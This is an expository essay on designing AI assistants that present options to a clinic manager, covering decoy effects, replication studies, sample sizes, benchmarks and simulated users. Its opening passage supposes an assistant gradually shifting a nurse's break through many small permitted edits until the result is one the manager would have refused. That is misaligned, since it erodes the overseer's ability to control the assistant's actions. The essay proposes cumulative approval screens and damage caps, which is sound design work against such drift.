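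Small changes can also add up to something the manager would have refused. Each week the assistant might move one nurse's break five minutes later to fit in another patient. Every move is minor, reversible and correctly listed, but after three months the break is an hour later. Requiring approval for each move might not have prevented this, because each request would have looked harmless too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that link a request to the earlier actions it builds on, so that the reviewer sees their combined effect. Huang and Zhou recommend limits on total damage, such as a spending cap, that apply however harmless the individual actions seem.

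The clinic could use both. The assistant might be allowed to move any break up to 15 minutes from its time in the timetable the manager last approved, but would have to ask before moving it further. Once a month, it would show her how the current timetable differs from the approved one, instead of the hundreds of steps in between. If the assistant takes 50 actions a day, 2% of them are unwanted, and she fails to notice a tenth of those, she misses about one error every ten working days. The monthly comparison gives her a second chance to find the two or so she has missed while she can still correct them.

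## Testing whether people still choose coherently

The monthly comparison lets the manager review changes she missed. But the clinic still won't know whether she would have chosen the same plan from a shorter list, or from the same list in a different order. To find out, a designer has to define coherent choice as something that can be counted.

### Four things to count

*Regularity* means that adding an option doesn't raise the share of people who choose any option already on the list. In symbols, if every option in list A is also in the longer list B, then for any option *x* in A,

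P(*x* chosen from A) ≥ P(*x* chosen from B)

Suppose 100 managers choose between text reminders and an evening session, and 40 pick the evening session. Another 100 choose from the same two plans plus a second evening session that is plainly worse than the first. If 49 of them pick the first evening session, that looks like a violation of regularity, though chance could easily produce a gap of nine in groups this small. Regularity applies to the share of people who pick each option, so a single choice can't violate it.

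*Transitivity* means that someone who prefers reminders to the nurse, and the nurse to the evening session, also prefers reminders to the evening session. People can violate it by judging each pair on a different attribute, such as speed in one comparison and patient contact in the next. Three plans form three pairs, which allow eight possible sets of answers. Two of these sets are circular, so someone answering at random would violate transitivity a quarter of the time. Five plans contain ten groups of three, so random answers would produce 2.5 circular groups on average.

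*Stability* means giving the same answer when asked the same question again later. The last measure is how often people choose a *dominated* option, one that is worse than another option on the list in at least one respect and better in none. Someone who has understood the list should almost never choose one.

### Decoys and compromises

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tested regularity with 153 business students, who chose among beers, cars, restaurants and three other kinds of product, each described by two numbers. In one example, a six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, while another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70. A third costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40. The first beer dominates the third because it has a higher rating at the same price, but the second doesn't because it costs more.

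People chose a dominated product of this kind, called a *decoy*, only 2% of the time. But adding a decoy raised the share of people who chose the product that dominated it by about nine percentage points on average. This *attraction effect* violates regularity.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. In 109 of the 552 recorded choices, they switched from one of the two remaining products to the other. In 69 of these cases, they switched away from the product that was similar to the decoy but better. In the other 40, they switched to it.

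If ordinary changes of mind are equally common in both directions, about 80 of the 109 changes had nothing to do with the decoys. Those 80 amount to roughly one choice in seven, even though students had only two products and two numbers to consider. A designer should therefore compare how often people change their choices on a long list with how often they do so on a short one, not with zero.

People also favour the middle option, which is known as the *compromise effect*. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) had 372 students choose among products that included calculators. The calculators all had the same price, but those with more functions were more likely to need repair. When the other two calculators had 24 and 32 functions, 26% of students chose the one with 16, compared with 48% when the others had 8 and 24. Across 11 products, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage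 points higher when it was in the middle. An assistant could cause this effect by adding one extravagant plan to the end of a list.

Simonson argues that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify. To test this, he told some students that a booklet would list their choices by name and that the class might ask them to defend their decisions. In this group, the share choosing a $1.90 beer rose from 11% when the decoy favoured its rival to 44% when the decoy favoured it. Among students who expected their choices to stay confidential, it rose only from 26% to 42%. The compromise effect was about the same in both groups. The clinic manager has to explain her choice to the nurses, so she may be more open to decoys than someone choosing in private.

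Later researchers have disagreed about how common the attraction effect is outside such experiments. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports that only 11 of 91 attempts to produce it succeeded reliably. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick and Baskin, 2014) argues that the effect may occur only when every attribute is represented by a number, and that a photograph of a hotel room can remove it. But *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found it in every combination of conditions tested, with graphs as well as numbers, though its strength depended on that format and on the order of the options. The clinic's redesigned screen shows minutes and budget shares as numbers in a table, so it is a sensible place to look for the effect.

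Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect. Suppose two plans each get 50% of choices, and a third then takes 10 points, all from the second. The first plan still has 50%, so regularity holds, but its share relative to the second has risen from 50% to 56%. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found robust effects on relative shares but only weak effects on absolute shares. *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* reports that decoys broke regularity only when they favoured the higher-quality brand. A test should record both relative and absolute shares, since a list can shift people's choices considerably without breaking regularity.

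### The physicians and the second drug

The best-known evidence that an extra option can disturb professionals' decisions comes from Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*. In the study, 287 family physicians in Ontario responded to a mailed scenario about a patient with osteoarthritis of the hip who was going to be referred to a surgeon. They could only refer him, or also start him on a new drug. The share who chose the referral alone was 53% when there was one drug to consider and 72% when there were two.

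Adding a drug had raised the share choosing an existing option by 19 points, which breaks regularity. Redelmeier and Shafir thought that some physicians found it hard to decide between the drugs and so started neither. They found similar discrepancies among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about artery surgery, and among legislators deciding about hospital closures. But the Stanford University News Service quotes their view that such psychological factors are "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions".

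The result has not held up well. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski repeated the osteoarthritis scenario with 190 physicians and found no difference between offering one drug and offering two. In a larger trial published in November 2025, *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues found the opposite of the original result. They gave 402 American physicians an updated hip scenario and a new one about back pain, in which an alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead of an opioid.

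| Share choosing a suggested alternative | One alternative | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Both scenarios | 44.0% | 62.1% |

People picking at random would also choose an alternative more often as the number of alternatives grew. But in the back-pain scenario, the share of physicians who chose one rose from 55% with two alternatives to 59% with three, then fell to 55% with four. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have grouped similar drugs together, which would have made the longer list easy to handle.

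The trial has its own weaknesses. Women made up 58% of one group and 41% of the other, a larger gap than random assignment usually produces. The researchers also told physicians that there was no single right answer, so the trial measured willingness to change course, not the quality of the decision. Even so, designers can no longer cite the 1995 study as proof that a second option makes professionals fall back on their existing plan. The 1995 study's method is still worth copying. It gives comparable groups the same options, adds one more for one group, and tests whether that group chooses any of the original options more often.

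### Why coherence is not enough

A manager who always takes the cheapest plan will pass all of these tests, because her choices are transitive and stable, and adding a decoy doesn't change them. But her choices will still be consistently wrong if her patients mainly need shorter waits.

Treating every change as a fault is also a mistake, because she may have learned something from the added option, as with the building that closes at seven. Huber and colleagues repeat an older example of a woman in a small town choosing between two hats. If the shop gets a second copy of one, she may prefer the other, because she doesn't want to see someone else wearing the same hat. Her choice breaks regularity, but it isn't foolish. A tester should therefore make sure that the added option gives no information about the others, and ask people who switch why they did.

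Some reversals also matter more than others. If two plans would save 8.9 and 9.0 minutes per patient, it hardly matters whether she picks the same one twice. It is therefore more useful to measure how many minutes the reversals lose than to count them.

Besides coherence, the test needs to measure how good the chosen option was, how long the choice took, how many people put it off, how many regretted it later, and how many undid it. None of these measures is enough alone. Quick choices may be careless, and people who never notice a mistake won't regret or undo it.

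### A test with four list lengths

A comparison of two lengths can't locate a turning point, let alone one that moves with the person and the task. The supplier of the clinic's assistant could run a better test with managers from many clinics:

1. Describe one clinic to everyone, with the same three minimum requirements for waiting time, budget and shifts. Prepare a pool of plans, half of which meet all three. The other half are known to be bad, because each breaks one requirement somewhere in its details.
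2. Assign each manager at random to a list of 2, 4, 8 or 12 plans from the pool, always half good and half bad. The good plans should be equally good on average at every length.
3. Shuffle the order separately for each manager, so that no plan benefits from its position.
4. Have each manager talk to the assistant before the list appears, as she would at work.
5. Give everyone the same time limit, and include a button for putting off the decision.
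6. Record the choice, the time taken and her confidence in the choice.
7. Four weeks later, ask whether she would still choose that plan, then show her the same list in a new order and let her choose again.

Because half the plans are bad, a random pick is wrong half the time however long the list is. This avoids a problem in the drone experiment, where guessing became less successful as the list grew. The conversation in step 4 can affect the choice that follows. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make standard choices in a chatbot. Beforehand, some answered simple yes-or-no questions, while others compared musicians whose pay and ratings the chatbot described only in relation to earlier musicians. The second conversation was more mentally demanding, and in some of the choices it made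 people more easily swayed by how the options were worded or more inclined to keep the existing arrangement.

Keeping quality constant tilts the test towards short lists. A real list of 12 is more likely to contain an exceptional plan, and this design removes that benefit to isolate the burden of choosing. To find out whether longer lists are better overall, the supplier should run a second version with plans drawn at random from everything the assistant writes, and compare the value of the plans people choose.

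The results should give the shares of good choices, bad choices and no choice for each list length. If long lists lead the least certain managers to put off deciding, the error rate among those who do choose could fall even though there are fewer good choices.

Testing regularity requires a separate comparison. One group chooses from a fixed list of plans, and another chooses from the same list plus a plainly worse copy of one plan. The supplier then checks whether a larger share of the second group chooses the original plan.

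### How many people it takes

For two groups with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of people in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise in errors from 20% to 30%, the part in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37. Dividing by 0.01 and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 290 people per group.

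| Rise in errors to detect | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 80 | 320 |
| 20% to 30% | 290 | 1,160 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 | 4,360 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes nearly four times as many people. The physician trial had only about 67 people for each of its longer lists, so it could reliably detect a gap between them only if the gap was about 24 percentage points or more. Its finding that three or four alternatives did no better than two is therefore weak evidence about where a turning point might be.

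These figures assume a single comparison. Comparing four lengths with one another takes six, so the supplier should set a stricter threshold for each to limit false alarms, which raises the number of people needed per group to about 450. Some people also drop out or answer carelessly. Altinger and colleagues excluded 11% of their participants for answering too fast or failing attention checks. The regularity test also needs large groups, with about 475 people in each of its two groups to detect a rise from 40% to 49%, as in the example of the evening sessions.

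The test would need fewer people if each manager made four decisions, one at each length, with different problems and in random order. A single comparison would then require about 290 people in total, or fewer if people who are careful in one decision tend to be careful in the others. But earlier choices may influence later ones. In the 1982 experiment, the decoy effect was about nine points between groups but only three when the same students chose twice, and Huber and colleagues suspected that students had repeated their earlier answers.

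Even with 1,160 people, the test won't locate the turning point exactly. If managers do best with 4 plans, the best number could be anywhere between 2 and 8, and performance may barely change within that range. The test is better suited to showing that 12 plans are too many than to showing whether 4 or 5 is best.

### Replacing people with software

Tests without people are cheaper, and some measure useful things. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants support a person's control over their own life. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model scored the assistants' replies, starting from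 ten points and deducting some for each fault.

The 25 models tested, released up to 2025, averaged 24% on asking clarifying questions, though the newest reached 62% to 81%. This matters at the clinic because the assistant should ask for the manager's minimum requirements before writing any plans. The models averaged 39% on deferring important decisions. Typically, they expressed hesitation but still made a recommendation.

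The scoring seems reasonable. When 468 people rated a sample of replies, the scoring model agreed with their average more closely than individual raters agreed with one another. But the benchmark covers single replies, not long conversations, and includes no human choices. An assistant could ask an excellent question, leave the decision to the manager, and still overload her with 12 plans. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the results as a score to maximise.

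Simulated users test the problem more directly, because a language model plays the person and makes the choice. But software doesn't tire of reading. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, put simulated shoppers through increasingly overloaded conversations about electronics. One simulator's purchase rate rose from 60% to 70%, and another's from 35% to 55%. With 40 conversations per condition, chance could explain the rises, but the simulated shoppers showed no sign of giving up.

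Li and colleagues corrected this by adding a module that makes shoppers hesitate. It estimates an overload effect, *d*, from the four moderators in the 2015 meta-analysis, using that study's own coefficients. Once a shopper has found something acceptable, the probability of buying it is

(1 − sin *d*) / 2

This is 50% when *d* is 0 and 26% when *d* is 0.5. With the module, the first simulator's purchase rate fell from 90% to 35% as overload increased. That decline follows from the formula, so it isn't new evidence that overload exists and can't reveal a kind of overload that the meta-analysis missed. The corrected shoppers may not even be more lifelike, because the average effect across real experiments was close to zero in 2010.

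Newer language models aren't necessarily better stand-ins for human participants. When Pilli and Nallur had models predict what their participants would choose, the results varied from problem to problem, and the GPT-4 family matched people more closely than the later GPT-5. Designers can use simulated users to rehearse a test and find faults such as a broken button or a plan whose description contradicts its heading, but not to learn how many plans a tired manager will read.

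### Signs of overload in live use

Most clinics will never run a trial, but they can watch what happens on ordinary days. Every sign has at least one innocent explanation.

| What the clinic notices | What else could explain it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| She takes longer to choose | The decision matters more, or she is consulting the nurses | Compare decisions of the same kind |
| She chooses faster | She knows the options well by now | See whether she still opens the descriptions |
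| She puts off more decisions | She is waiting for a fact | Ask what she is waiting for |
| She picks the first plan more often | The ranking has improved | Occasionally shuffle plans with similar scores |
| She undoes more | Undo has become easier, or she is trying things out | Ask for a short reason |
| She undoes less | The assistant makes fewer mistakes | Look for missed errors in the monthly comparison |
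| She asks the assistant to choose | The decision is trivial | See which decisions she hands over |

High user ratings are poor evidence that people are still choosing coherently. People liked ChatGPT's long lists of songs even when they thought the lists were longer than necessary. An analysis of real conversations with Claude, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that users gave favourable ratings to conversations that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality.

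The clinic can separate overload from most of these other explanations by randomly varying the number of options. For small questions, such as how to word a message, the assistant could show sometimes three options and sometimes six. If the manager puts off or reverses more decisions when she sees six, the longer list is the likely cause, because nothing else should differ on average. At ten questions a day, she would make about 200 such choices in a month, or 100 with each list length. That is enough to detect a jump in the reversal rate from 20% to about 38%, but detecting a rise to 25% would take most of a year.
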